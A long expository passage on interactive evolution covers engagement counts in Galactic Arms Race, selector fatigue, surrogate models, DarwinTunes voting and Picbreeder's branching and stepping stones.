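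*Interactive Genetic Engineering of Evolved Video Game Content* (Hastings and Stanley, 2010) describes a later version of the game that let players change weapons deliberately. In its Weapons Lab, a player could adjust the strengths of a network's connections and immediately fire the weapon to see the effect. Once saved, the altered weapon joined the others in the gene pool, and other players might find its offspring. The program still chose parent weapons by how often players fired them.

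### Equal counts, different causes

Hastings and colleagues took frequent firing as a sign that players liked a weapon. They realised that some players might choose weapons for their looks rather than their power, but they saw no need to find out which mattered more, because the algorithm would amplify whichever quality players acted on. That argument works if people use things only because they like something about them.

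The game's server saved every weapon that a player had fired more than 800 times, as a record of popular designs. Suppose it saved these three:

| Weapon | Enemies destroyed | Shots per enemy | Total shots |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Confusing | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| Only usable one | 60 | 15 | 900 |

Suppose three players each fire a weapon 900 times. The first player's weapon is accurate, and the player enjoys using it. The second player's weapon has a curved spray that the player keeps misjudging, so most of the shots are attempts to correct the previous one. The third player has two other weapons that fire sideways, as the game's weapons sometimes did, and so uses the only one that fires forwards. Someone who saw only the total number of shots couldn't tell these weapons apart.

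Breeding from each of these weapons would have a different result. Offspring of the good weapon would tend to be accurate, as the designers intended. Offspring of the confusing weapon would tend to inherit the curve that caused the extra shots. This would be selection, not drift, but it would make the weapons more confusing. The player used the only usable weapon because it fired forwards, and would have used any other weapon that did so about as often. Its colour and the width of its spray would also become more common, but by random drift, since they had nothing to do with why the player used it.

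Visitors to *Eden* could also produce equal counts for different reasons. One might stand by a screen because the singing is beautiful, another because she is trying to work out what the shapes are, and a third because he is waiting for a friend. If they stay equally long, the same amount of food grows. Similarly, if a chatbot is trained on engagement, an unclear answer might prompt another message just as a good one might.

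The count is better evidence of liking when people can easily stop or switch. *Galactic Arms Race* mostly allows this, because players can leave a new weapon where it is, replace one they hold, or exchange it for a starter. They are unlikely to keep using a confusing weapon for long once they have found a better one. Visitors to *Eden* could leave at any time but couldn't switch from one creature to another in the same cell, so their leaving was weak evidence about any particular creature.

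The game's server recorded kills as well as shots, and evolved weapons needed about 16 shots per kill on average. This ratio would distinguish the good weapon from the confusing one. But if the program bred from the weapons with the best ratio, it would be using a written fitness function and would penalise a weapon that people enjoyed mainly for its looks.

The ratio wouldn't show that a player used a weapon only for lack of anything else, since 15 shots per enemy is close to the average. To test for this, the researchers would have to offer the player a good alternative and see how the count changed. They could also check whether the most-used weapons were the best liked by asking a small sample of players to rate the weapons they had fired, which wouldn't interrupt everyone else's game.

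## Selector fatigue and its remedies

Asking people to judge every variant shows what they like more clearly than counting what they do, but it tires them. Selector fatigue is the loss of attention, consistency or willingness that limits how many variants a person can judge. Researchers use "fatigue" to mean that people stop judging, judge less consistently, or grow bored with what they liked before, and each of these changes affects the evolving population differently.

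### Stopping, wavering and boredom

Stopping is the easiest sign of fatigue to measure. Pallez, Brisson and Baccino (2008), in *Towards a human eye behavior model by applying Data Mining Techniques*, showed people screens of eight coloured squares, asked them to find the lightest, and let each person continue until tired. In a week and a half, 81 people judged 7,350 screens, or about 91 each. Nearly everyone averaged between half a second and 3.5 seconds per screen, so 91 screens took at most five or six minutes. The colours were random rather than evolved, and people might have lasted longer if their choices had improved later screens.

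A tired person may also carry on but judge less consistently. Takagi cited fluctuations in ratings, which measure inconsistency but don't show that it grows as people tire. To show that, an experimenter would have to find more errors late in a session than early in it. The colour experiment was well suited to this test, because a formula can give the lightness of each square and the program numbered every screen. But Pallez and colleagues reported only an overall rate. People chose the lightest square about half the time, compared with one time in eight for guessing.

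The evidence on boredom comes from experiments, described by Takagi, in which people compared different ways of processing speech. When every variant used the same recording, the differences were easier to hear, but the listeners became bored and tired. Changing the recording with each generation worked significantly better than keeping one throughout or assigning recordings at random. These listeners were bored with the recordings. To find out whether people also stop liking a variant they chose earlier, researchers would have to ask them to rate it several times in a session.

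### A budget of 300 pictures

Takagi's limit of 10 or 20 generations is a rule of thumb, and he did not cite an experiment for it. Populations are small because pictures have to fit on one screen for people to compare them, and because people have to remember each sound or film while they play the next. Playing twenty ten-second tunes once each per generation would take 67 minutes over twenty generations.

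Pictures are quicker to judge, but the number seen in a session is still small. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures drawn by CPPNs, with AI models in place of the people. Each screen showed 15 images, and a session lasted 20 generations, just under the average for Picbreeder's human users. A session therefore displays 15 × 20 = 300 variants, but fewer are new because each screen repeats the parents from the one before. With one parent per round and a random first screen, 281 are new.

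If an automatic fitness function took a millisecond per variant, it would score 300 variants in 0.3 seconds and 3.6 million in an hour. Takagi thought the limit on how many variants a person can judge was less damaging than this comparison suggests. Evolutionary search tends to improve fastest in its early generations, and interactive evolution only has to reach a region of satisfactory variants.

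The average session on Picbreeder isn't a direct measure of fatigue, since people also stop when they have a picture they like.

### How noise turns selection into drift

A simple formula shows what inconsistent judgement does to a population. Suppose that a person who judged carefully would value two variants at *a* and *b*. The chance of picking the first over the second is

P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*a* − *b*)))

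The number *k* measures how strongly the difference in value affects the choice. A tired selector has a smaller *k*. If *k* is zero, the selector is equally likely to choose either option, whatever their values.

Suppose a population has ten flowers, one worth 7 to the selector and nine worth 5. The program repeatedly shows two of them at random, the person picks one, and a copy of it replaces the other, until all ten are alike. There is no mutation. The number of better flowers changes only when the pair contains one of each kind. It then rises by one with probability P, the chance that the person picks the better flower, and otherwise falls by one. Let *r* be the ratio (1 − P)/P, which equals exp(−*k*(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the values of the better and ordinary flowers and *k* measures how consistently the person picks the flower they value more. The chance that the better flower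 takes over from a single copy is then (1 − *r*)/(1 − *r*¹⁰).

| *k* | Chance of picking the better flower | Chance that it takes over |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 21% |
| 0 | 50% | 10% |

In the last row, the better flower has the same one-in-ten chance as any other, so the population changes only by random drift. It still ends up uniform, and someone who saw only the result might think the selector had strong tastes.

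Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, included random selection as a control for drift. They evolved simulated soft robots in populations of 30 for 50 generations. A vision-language model (an AI model that takes both images and text) compared pairs of robots and picked the one that moved more "adorably", "weirdly" or in some other named manner. The average genetic difference between robots fell to 33.9 under random selection and below 20 under each of the five named manners. Drift alone therefore made the robots more alike, and selecting for a named manner increased the effect.

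Boredom, by contrast, lowers the value of a familiar variant in the formula and leaves *k* unchanged. If a selector with *k* = 1.5 has seen the better flower so often that its value falls from 7 to 4, they will pick it over an ordinary flower only 18% of the time. Selection still changes the population, but toward a different result.

A tired person's errors may also follow a pattern. Someone who always clicks the top-left image chooses by position, which offspring don't inherit, so the population drifts. Someone who saves effort by clicking the brightest image selects for brightness. Miyazaki and colleagues controlled for position by showing the model each pair of robots twice, with their positions swapped the second time, and accepting the result only if the model picked the same robot both times.

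Takagi's report that search tolerated measured fluctuations in human judgement fits the middle of the table better than the bottom. With *k* = 0.5, a single better flower has a 63% chance of taking over, but three of them have a 95% chance, so moderate noise mainly endangers a good variant while it is rare. Takagi was describing people who tried to keep to one standard, so his result is weak evidence about people too tired to care. Tolerance also depends on the algorithm, and Pei and Takagi warned that algorithms sensitive to noise perform poorly with human ratings unless they filter out the noise.

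Earle and colleagues tested noise in their rebuilt Picbreeder by replacing some of the models' choices with random ones. When a quarter of the choices were random, a score for the visual variety of the whole collection rose from 0.614 to 0.638, and a score for depicting recognisable objects barely changed, from 0.087 to 0.088. When all choices were random, the scores were 0.610 and 0.082. Some noise seems to have helped the search explore, although the researchers concluded that it reduced the quality of the images. But both scores changed little even when every choice was random, so they are weak measures of what a selector contributes. Random choices would probably hinder a person with a particular picture in mind more than they affect a large shared collection.

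### Asking the person for less

The simplest remedy is a coarser rating scale. Takagi noted that nobody can reliably tell 62 points from 63 on a scale of 100, and that trying to is tiring. In tests with people, scales of five or seven levels significantly reduced fatigue. A coarser scale does lose information. If each of five grades covers 20 points, variants worth 62 and 79 receive the same grade, and the choice between them is random. In simulations, this slowed the search significantly only after several tens or hundreds of generations, by which time a human selector would normally have stopped.

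People also find it easier to compare two variants at a time than to give marks. A knockout tournament among *n* variants needs *n* − 1 comparisons, so it becomes long in a large population, with 99 comparisons for 100 variants. It also ranks only the winner reliably, since a strong variant may lose to the eventual winner in the first round.

In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues kept a population of 100 to limit drift but showed the user only a few members, and not in every generation. The user picked the best of those shown, or the best and the worst, and the program estimated the fitness of every other member of the population from its similarity to those picks. They tested the method on Onemax, a standard problem in which each variant is a string of ones and zeros and the aim is to get as many ones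 as possible. With strings of 100 digits, the method needed about a tenth as many user evaluations as an ordinary interactive search with a small population.

The method discards some of the variants that the user hasn't seen. No unseen variant can receive a higher estimate than the user's favourite, even if it is better. Suppose the goal is a string of 100 digits with as many ones as possible, and the favourite has 60. An unseen string with 70 ones might differ from the favourite in 30 places, while another with 59 ones differs in only one. If similarity is the number of matching digits, the worse string scores 99 and the better one 70. Similarity is harder to measure for pictures. Takagi gave the example of faces, where the eyebrows and mouth affect the impression far more than the hair and nose, but a simple measure of distance counts them all equally.

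This experiment also used simulated users. Quiroz and colleagues added noise to the users' choices, but simulated users cannot tire. The tenfold saving is therefore in the number of decisions, and the researchers did not measure whether a person would feel less tired or last longer.

Eye tracking goes further because it doesn't require users to judge variants at all. Pallez, Collard and colleagues (2008), in *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user fatigue in IEC*, proposed that a variant's fitness should rise the longer and more often a person looks at it. Pupil width would also count, as a sign of concentration. They estimated that this would at least double the number of generations. Eye trackers were expensive, so they asked users to follow their own gaze with a mouse, which they admitted was tedious. The colours in their trial became brighter over nine generations, but users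 could also click on a favourite to raise its fitness, so the trial didn't show that looking alone was enough.

The experiment with 81 people used a real eye tracker and gave a less encouraging result. Pallez and colleagues trained a model to sort each square into one of five lightness classes based on how people had looked at it. The model was right 28.8% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. It put 63% of all squares in the darkest class, including 39% of those that belonged in the lightest. People never looked directly at some squares, perhaps because they could judge them from the corner of the eye, and repeated looks seemed to indicate doubt. A program that bred from the most-watched variants would favour those that were hard to judge as well as those people liked, much as *Galactic Arms Race* could favour a confusing weapon.

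### Surrogate selectors

Another remedy is a surrogate selector, a model trained on people's past judgements to score variants in their place. It can score as many variants as computing time allows. The reward models used to train AI systems are a later example. Branching instead spreads the work over many human selectors, who start new lineages from one another's published variants.

In *GP-Music*, Johanson and Poli (1998) built an early surrogate for a user's ratings of short tunes. Their program represented each tune as a tree of functions that joined, repeated or reversed notes, and a user rated the tunes. Runs of 20 tunes over 10 generations, or 200 ratings, produced pleasant music. Johanson and Poli then trained a neural network on a user's ratings. According to seminar slides by Arnold (2012), they collected 200 ratings on a scale of 1 to 100, trained the network on half and tested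 it on the other half. Its average error was 7.16 points, which they considered a success.

With the network as selector, the researchers could run 500 tunes for 50 generations, a total of 25,000 ratings and 125 times as many as in a run by hand. Despite the extra search, their own impression was that the best tunes were pleasant but generally not as nice as those that people had bred. Arnold adds that longer automatic runs were not consistently better.

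One likely reason is that selection favors candidates that the surrogate overrates. Suppose a person would give every tune in a batch 60 points, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed. An average error of 7.16 points then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9. The network's highest score will average about 77 among 20 tunes and about 87 among 500. The top tune is no better than the rest, and the network overrates it more as the number of tunes grows.

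Heredity then makes the problem worse. A person's mistakes vary, so a tune overrated in one round will probably get a lower mark in the next, but a trained network makes the same error each time it scores the same tune. If it overrates repeated notes, tunes with repeated notes leave more offspring, which inherit the repetition. Mutations that add more repetition raise the score again. The repetition spreads by selection, not drift, although no person prefers it.

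After 50 generations of selection by the network, the population may consist of tunes unlike any that the user rated. The error of 7.16 points gives little indication of how well the network would rate such tunes, because the test tunes came from the same series as the training tunes. The programmer can bring the user back from time to time to correct the direction of selection. Takagi described a system for detecting damage in stainless steel that used human judgement only in every hundredth generation. But each correction requires some of the human effort that the surrogate was meant to save.

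A surrogate must learn from a person who will soon tire, and Pei and Takagi noted that the search may end before the program has enough ratings to build a model. One solution is to start with the model of an earlier user whose ratings look similar, but this works badly when tastes differ. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, met this problem when people scored designs for a vibrating part of a tiny machine. A predictor with only four hand-written rules matched the user's score 77% of the time on average, which Kamalian and colleagues equated to 51% less human effort. Four machine-learning methods did well in validation tests but did worse than the rules on data from the user test, because people scored so differently.

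Predicting people's ratings accurately doesn't necessarily make them less tired. Takagi reported on a display that arranged variants by predicted rating to make them easier to compare. The predictions performed well in simulation, but a test with people showed no significant reduction in fatigue.

Surveys of the field still treat selector fatigue as an unsolved problem. Pei and Takagi counted 1,267 papers on interactive evolution up to 2017 and called fatigue the main issue for research on its algorithms. In *Three Research Directions of Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Takagi (2018) wrote that fatigue was especially serious when ordinary users, rather than researchers, did the judging. *A comprehensive survey on interactive evolutionary computation* (2024) still listed improvements to the algorithms as one of the field's five research directions.

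With vision-language models, researchers can now replace the human selector without first collecting that person's ratings. *Evolution & Foundation* (2026) describes an art system in which Google's Gemini makes each selection and the program records its stated reasons. Miyazaki and colleagues compared their model with human selectors, who found the repeated judging noticeably tiring. The people agreed with the model on only some of the individual pairs, yet both bred robots with broadly similar shapes and movements. Partial disagreement on single choices may therefore matter less than a consistent difference in preference.

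In the rebuilt Picbreeder, the models at first published images quickly and ended their sessions early, so Earle and colleagues had to impose the 20 generations. A selector can evidently stop early without being tired. The models' collection also seemed to the researchers less evocative and less diverse than the one people had made. Giving the models a wider range of written personalities increased the variety but also spread vague, noisy images through the collection. The researchers suspected that some of these images were adversarial, meaning that the models responded favourably to them even though they showed nothing a person would recognise.

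## Combining many selectors by votes or by branches

A website can divide the judging among thousands of people, so that nobody judges long enough to tire. It then needs a rule for combining their choices. In a voting design, everyone judges the same population, and the program breeds from the variants with the most votes or the highest average rating. In a branching design, each person picks a starting point and breeds a separate lineage from it, while the original stays available to everyone else.

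The rule matters most when people disagree. Suppose a hundred people judge a spiky creature, a rounded one and one in between. Half rate the spiky creature 9 out of 10 and the rounded one 1, the other half do the reverse, and everyone gives the in-between creature 6. Averaging the ratings makes the in-between creature the winner, with 6 against 5 for each of the others. If each person votes for one favourite instead, the in-between creature gets no votes, because it is nobody's favourite, and the other two tie. With branching, half the people breed spikier creatures, the other half breed rounder ones, and neither group affects the other.

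### One population, many voters

The Living Image Project, a website that ran from September 2006 to November 2007, showed visitors a shared population of colour images and let them vote for their favourites. Each person could vote up to 25 times a day, and a new generation replaced the old one after 300 votes. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report in *Picbreeder* that the project collected 8,346 votes and completed 25 generations, about one every 17 days, whereas one person using Sims's program could breed 25 generations in minutes.

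Secretan and colleagues blamed the number of people needed for each round of selection and the lack of coordination among them. A visitor who saw the beginnings of a fish in one image could not ask the others to vote for it.

Voting can be faster than this. The second version of International Interactive Genetic Art, an early web project that averaged users' ratings, reached nearly 4,000 generations of ten images each. Taylor and colleagues put its traffic at just over 115,000 page views, or about 29 per generation. The Living Image Project used more than ten times that many votes per generation. The random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of votes, so ten times the votes cut it to about a third.

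Averaging also doesn't reduce fatigue if everyone still judges everything. In *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, Hall and Yaman (2024) had five people rate images drawn by a neural network trained on paintings. Each person rated all 15 images in each of 25 generations, for a total of 375 ratings, as many as a single selector would have made. Using five raters did reduce the influence of any one person's taste. Evolution by an automatic aesthetic score did not make the images more attractive than random ones, and Hall and Yaman concluded that this required human guidance.

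Electric Sheep, which Scott Draves described in 2005, spreads the work of selection much more widely. It has run since 1999 as a screen saver that displays fractal animations called sheep, and people can vote for the ones they like. They don't have to visit a museum or sit through a session, so the same population can evolve for years. But a screen saver normally appears when nobody is using the computer, so many sheep must play with nobody watching. The people who happen to be watching and bother to vote decide which sheep breed.

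### Music bred by public vote

DarwinTunes, an online music experiment, tested whether voting had improved the population. MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, started with eight-second, computer-generated loops of sound. The genotype of a loop was a small program that set its notes, instruments and tempo. To create a varied population, the researchers mated two random founders, nicknamed Adam and Eve, and let their descendants breed for 100 generations without human choice, according to the technology site New Atlas.

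DarwinTunes always held 100 loops. Listeners rated them on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it", without seeing anyone else's ratings. Whenever 20 loops had received ratings, the program bred from the best ten and replaced all 20 with offspring, so each generation renewed only a fifth of the population.

MacCallum and colleagues reported that 6,931 listeners gave 85,533 ratings over 2,513 generations. Each listener gave about 12 ratings on average, which took less than two minutes of listening. Each of the 50,480 loops received fewer than two ratings on average, so one or two people often decided whether a loop would breed. Selection could still work because related loops shared traits. If listeners misjudged one loop with a good rhythm, they or other listeners would still rate others with the same rhythm.

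The ratings from the run couldn't show whether the music had improved, because listeners heard each loop alongside others of about the same age. Their expectations may also have risen, as Eiben and Smith noted of interactive evolution in general. The researchers took a random sample of loops from all generations and asked people to rate them without knowing which generation each came from. Average appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off, with little further gain over the last three-quarters of the run, according to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*.

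Two musical traits, chord clarity and rhythmic complexity, followed the same course, and both were associated with higher ratings. The researchers also bred control populations without selection to see how much mutation and mating alone changed the music.

MacCallum and colleagues used Price's equation to separate the effect of selection from that of imperfect copying. They found that most of the levelling-off came from a fall in the fidelity of copying, rather than from the loops becoming as good as they could get or listeners no longer preferring some to others. Suppose the loops that breed are 0.4 points more appealing than the average of their batch. If their offspring are just as appealing, the next batch's average is 0.4 points higher. If the offspring are on average 0.4 points less appealing than their parents, the average doesn't rise, even though listeners are choosing as well as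 before.

The researchers also estimated which combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity would be most appealing, and the loops had not reached it. The estimate covers only these two traits, so it doesn't rule out some other limit on how good the loops could become.

They suggested two reasons why offspring fell short of their parents. Crossover may have separated genes that worked well together, such as those for a rhythm and the chords that suited it. Good loops may also have been so finely balanced that most mutations spoiled them. Chris Adami, who wrote a commentary on the experiment, favoured the first reason. The BEACON Center, an evolution research centre, noted in a summary of his commentary that the two appealing traits were highly correlated and that sexual recombination was probably separating them.

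On this account, the program's breeding method limited the music more than the voting did. Someone who saw only the flat ratings might have concluded that listeners had got what they wanted. The program also discarded good loops after they bred, so listeners could not go back to them when the offspring were worse.

Voters don't necessarily push a population toward a single compromise either. *μTunes* describes a similar experiment in which people's votes determined the fitness of single-line melodies. The melodies became simpler and more consonant, with more varied rhythms, and the population showed rudimentary signs of splitting into genres.

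DarwinTunes is a less certain guide to music outside the laboratory. In a published reply, Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012) treated the relative strength of selection and transformation in culture as an open question. People who pass on a song often change it deliberately, whereas the program's mutations were random. According to O'Connell's *A musical evolution*, MacCallum and colleagues themselves noted that composers work on music before releasing it and that other people's preferences influence consumers. The experiment excluded that influence by hiding the ratings.

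### How Picbreeder draws and complicates its pictures

Picbreeder, which opened on 1 August 2007, let users continue each other's work and did not combine their votes. Its genotype is a CPPN, the kind of network that shaped the weapons in *Galactic Arms Race*. A colour picture of 500 by 400 pixels can take about 10 to the power 1,444,944 forms, by McCormack's count, and nearly all of them look like static. A CPPN makes structured pictures much more likely because it calculates every pixel with the same set of functions:

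1. The network receives a pixel's horizontal position *x*, its vertical position *y* and its distance from the centre.
2. Each node multiplies its inputs by the weights of their connections, adds them up and applies one function to the total. The function may be a sine, a cosine, a bell curve, an S-shaped curve or the identity, which passes the total on unchanged.
3. Three output nodes give the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness.

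Suppose *x* and *y* run from −1 to 1 and a sine node receives 10*x*. If its output sets the brightness, the picture has vertical stripes. A new connection that adds 2*y* to the node's input tilts the stripes. Passing the sine through a bell curve doubles the number of stripes, because the bell curve peaks each time the sine crosses zero, which happens twice per cycle. A bell curve applied directly to *x* gives the same value on the left and the right, which makes it easy to produce faces and animals.

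The evolutionary algorithm that adds these parts is called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies). Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen developed it for artificial neural networks. NEAT begins with small networks and occasionally adds a node or a connection as it copies them. It starts small because nobody knows beforehand how many nodes it takes to draw a face, and a search that began with very large networks would have too many settings to explore.

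Sims's expressions grew in a similar way, but Picbreeder's designers left out his blurs and ready-made textures to avoid building an artistic style into the program. They acknowledged that Sims's pictures might be at least as attractive as Picbreeder's. Picbreeder was more unusual in how often its pictures looked like recognisable things such as faces, fish and birds.

By August 2010 the average published image had a network of about 50 nodes and 147 connections. Network size correlated with the number of generations behind an image, at 0.95 for nodes and 0.97 for connections. NEAT tends to add nodes and connections even when the selector chooses at random, so this growth doesn't show that people preferred complicated networks. In Price's equation, the growth could come entirely from the term for imperfect copying.

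To see what random choice would produce, Secretan and colleagues evolved CPPNs for about as many generations as the images on Picbreeder, but picked the parents at random. The resulting pictures had more structure than random pixels but didn't resemble anything familiar. They judged this by eye and printed only a few examples. Still, the comparison suggests that the faces and animals on Picbreeder depended on people choosing them.

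### Publishing and branching

A Picbreeder user sees 15 images, selects from one to 14 of them as parents and presses a button to produce the next 15. More experienced users can go back to an earlier generation, change the size of the mutations, or evolve the colours separately from the shapes. When an image seems good enough, the user publishes it on the site with descriptive tags.

Anyone who likes a published image can branch it. The site copies the image's network, and the copy becomes the parent of the first generation in a new session. The original doesn't change, and several people can evolve different images from it. If a branch turns out worse than its parent, the parent is still available, unlike a parent loop in DarwinTunes.

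Secretan and colleagues give an example of how branching saves users work. One user needed 40 generations to evolve a landscape from a random start. A later user branched that landscape and evolved a different one in 14 generations, because the new picture kept the shoreline, skyline and general layout.

An earlier system called Faust let musicians branch from each other's saved songs, but they had to edit the notes themselves, which required some musical knowledge. Another website, Imagebreeder, let people save evolved pictures to a common pool but not continue anyone else's, so no picture could evolve for more generations than one person was willing to breed.

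Branching also needs fewer judgements per generation, since one person's choice is enough to produce one. The Living Image Project took 8,346 votes to produce 25 generations. At Picbreeder's average session length, that many choices would have been enough for about 410 published images.

### What three years of branching produced

By 1 August 2010, Picbreeder held more than 7,500 published images, of which the researchers had made 827. Users had branched 88.1% of the images from earlier ones. The session that produced an image lasted 20.31 generations on average, but the image's whole ancestry averaged 151.16 generations, spread over 9.75 earlier sessions. Each generation of choosing therefore contributed to about seven published images on average (151.16 / 20.31).

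Half of the sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer, which the averages don't show. These figures exclude sessions that people abandoned without publishing.

Users also collaborated less than one might infer from the 88.1% figure. They could branch their own images, so an ancestral session isn't necessarily another person's work. Active users influenced an average of 2.30 others through branching, but the median was zero, so at least half influenced nobody.

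Secretan and colleagues defined a top-rated image as one with at least three ratings and an average rating of 3.0 or more. Of the 763 images that qualified, 98.03% took more than 20 generations to evolve, which is Takagi's upper limit for a single user. This is good evidence that branching lets a community go further than one person normally would, but it doesn't show that the extra generations made the images better. The top-rated images beyond the limit took an average of 153.92 generations, almost the same as the 151.16 for all published images.

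Among images with at least one rating, the average rating correlated only weakly with the number of generations (0.088) and the number of nodes (0.12). In a sample of images published in July 2009, the number of people who branched an image had almost no correlation with its number of generations (−0.02).

The researchers compared this with art, where people still admire the *Mona Lisa* after centuries of later painting. Two features of the data could also hide an improvement. The average image had only 1.37 ratings, and averages of so few ratings are noisy, which weakens any correlation. The collection also contains only images that someone chose to publish. If people publish after a few generations only when they have been lucky, the short lineages in the collection will be unusually good. DarwinTunes avoided this problem because its sample came from all the loops in the population.

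The site also depended on a few people. It had received more than 85,000 visits but had slightly over 500 registered users, and Secretan and colleagues described most visitors as spectators. Early visitors left so quickly that the team added a button that let people start evolving images without signing up. Anonymous users eventually contributed 15.5% of the published images. One registered user published more than 2,500 images, about a third of the collection. The ten most prolific users, about 2% of those registered, made over half of the top-rated images.

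Branching gave everyone the same power over a lineage, but the people who spent the most time on the collection had the most influence over it. The Living Image Project limited this kind of influence by capping each person's daily votes.

### Popularity and the front page

People can branch only the images they find, and Picbreeder's front page influenced which images they found. It showed some of the top-rated images, the images with the most branches, a selection of the best new images and eight images chosen at random. The site also ranked its users by how many of their recent images had become top-rated, which gave them a reason to publish images that others would like.

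An image on the front page is likely to get more views, and therefore more chances to be rated or branched, which can keep it there. Ratings thus influenced which images reproduced, even though each user bred images alone.

An image needed at least three ratings to enter the top-rated list, so one rated 3.0 by three people could enter, while one given the highest possible rating by only two could not. An average of 3.0 was enough to appear among the best new images, so a single early rating could decide whether a new image had a chance to appear there and collect more.

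This kind of feedback can make an image look like a clear favourite when it won by random drift. In a simple model, two equally good images each start with one branch, and each new user branches one of them with a probability proportional to the number of branches it already has. After 100 users, every split of the new branches from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally likely, so there is a 22% chance that one image has received at least 90 of them. If each user tossed a coin instead, a split that uneven would almost never happen.

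Picbreeder's real users didn't follow this rule, and how much of an image's success came from exposure can't be determined from the site's figures. An average of 1.09 users branched each top-rated image, compared with 0.27 for all images. Users may have branched the top-rated images because they were better, or because the front page displayed them. Some may also have rated an image after deciding to branch it.

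Top-rated images also had more top-rated children, averaging 0.37 against 0.09 for all images. Secretan and colleagues took this as a reason to promote promising images. But this difference and the difference in branching are both about fourfold, so top-rated images may have had more top-rated children only because more people branched them. The researchers found both differences highly significant with a standard test, but that test assumes the images are independent, and many shared an ancestor or a maker.

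Secretan and colleagues could have used the eight random images as an experiment, but they reported no such test. They would have had to record which random images each visitor saw and hide the average rating, which the site printed under each image, from some visitors. They could then have compared how often people branched highly rated and unrated images that had the same exposure.

The researchers found a limit to what promoting favourites could achieve. Top-rated images averaged 0.37 top-rated children each, so about 280 of the 763 had a top-rated parent. The rest had parents outside the category or began from random images, so the researchers concluded that the site should keep every published image, including unpopular ones.

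## Stepping stones in lineages that nobody planned

Picbreeder kept unpopular images because some of them had popular descendants. An image can also descend from one that looks nothing like it. A stepping stone is an intermediate form that leads to a valued result without resembling it. The stepping-stone argument is that some valued forms have ancestors that a search aimed at those forms would have discarded.

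Supporters of the argument have also made two stronger claims that don't follow from this: that most valued forms have such ancestors, and that people can't find a form by aiming at it. The evidence for those claims is weaker.

### The alien face and the car

The best-known example is a picture of a car that Stanley, one of Picbreeder's makers, described in his lecture slides *The Picbreeder Experiment*. He had branched an alien's face that another user had published, because he wanted more alien faces. During breeding, the alien's eyes moved down the picture and turned into wheels. He wrote that if he had wanted a car, he would never have selected the alien, because it didn't look like a car. He wouldn't have bred the alien himself either, so the car depended on somebody with different interests.

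Stanley's slides show similar ancestors for a teapot, a penguin, a lamp and the planet Jupiter. He concluded from these cases that "you can only find things by not looking for them". But he was looking for alien faces when he found the car. His story shows that a person pursuing one goal can accidentally serve another, which is different from having no goal. Once he noticed the wheels, he could also breed deliberately for a better car, as Dawkins bred for better insects after he saw the first likeness.

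Whether a search for cars would have discarded the alien also depends on how the search compares pictures. A person judging pictures by what they depict would have rejected the alien's face, but a program comparing brightness point by point might have kept it, because two dark eyes on a pale head partly resemble two dark wheels under a pale body.

Picbreeder's ratings cover many more images but are less direct evidence. Secretan and colleagues found that most top-rated images did not have a top-rated parent. If the 763 top-rated images began from random ones as often as other images did, roughly 390 of them had a parent that was not top-rated.

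Someone who branched only top-rated images would therefore have missed most of the parents of top-rated images. Many of those parents may have had too few ratings to qualify. Ratings also don't measure how closely a parent resembles its offspring. A poor picture of a skull may be the parent of a good one, but it wouldn't count as a stepping stone in the sense used here.

### Aiming at pictures that people had already bred

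Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested the argument by using six Picbreeder images as targets and replacing the human selector with a fitness function. They used Picbreeder's own software and the same kind of network, a CPPN, so they knew this software and network could produce all six images.

The function compared a candidate with the target at 128 × 128 points, using the brightness at each point and the change in brightness between neighbouring points. If a feature had the value *c* in the candidate and *t* in the target, the difference between them counted as

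*d* = 1 − exp(−5|*c* − *t*|)

This difference is zero for a perfect match and approaches one for a bad match. The candidate's fitness was 1 − *E*², where *E* is the average of all these differences, and a run succeeded if it produced an image with a fitness above 0.75.

Woolley and Stanley ran the program 20 times for each target. Each run could last up to 30,000 generations of 150 images, or 4.5 million images in total. Picbreeder's users reached the picture known as the Skull in 74 generations of 15 images, or about 1,100 images.

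| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections in the copy | Connections in the original |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

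Woolley and Stanley blamed the program's use of resemblance to the target as a guide. The Skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A single user bred the original Eye, and its ancestors looked nothing like an eye for about the first seven generations. In the program's one successful run for the Eye, the intermediate images did look like the target, and the run took 4,840 generations.

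One could object that the fitness function was crude. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a point that is off by 0.5 counts as 92% different, so slightly improving a very wrong point barely raised fitness. Woolley and Stanley replied that a better measure of resemblance would make matters worse, because it would select more strongly against the early ancestors.

Woolley and Stanley also thought that aiming at a target produces badly organised networks. Suppose the target is a face, and one candidate has a symmetrical pattern in the wrong place while another has a single dark blot where the left eye should be. If the blot scores higher, the program breeds from it and must later add separate parts for the right eye. With the symmetrical candidate, one change could have moved both sides together. They attributed the large networks that copied Simple and Crescent to many such repairs.

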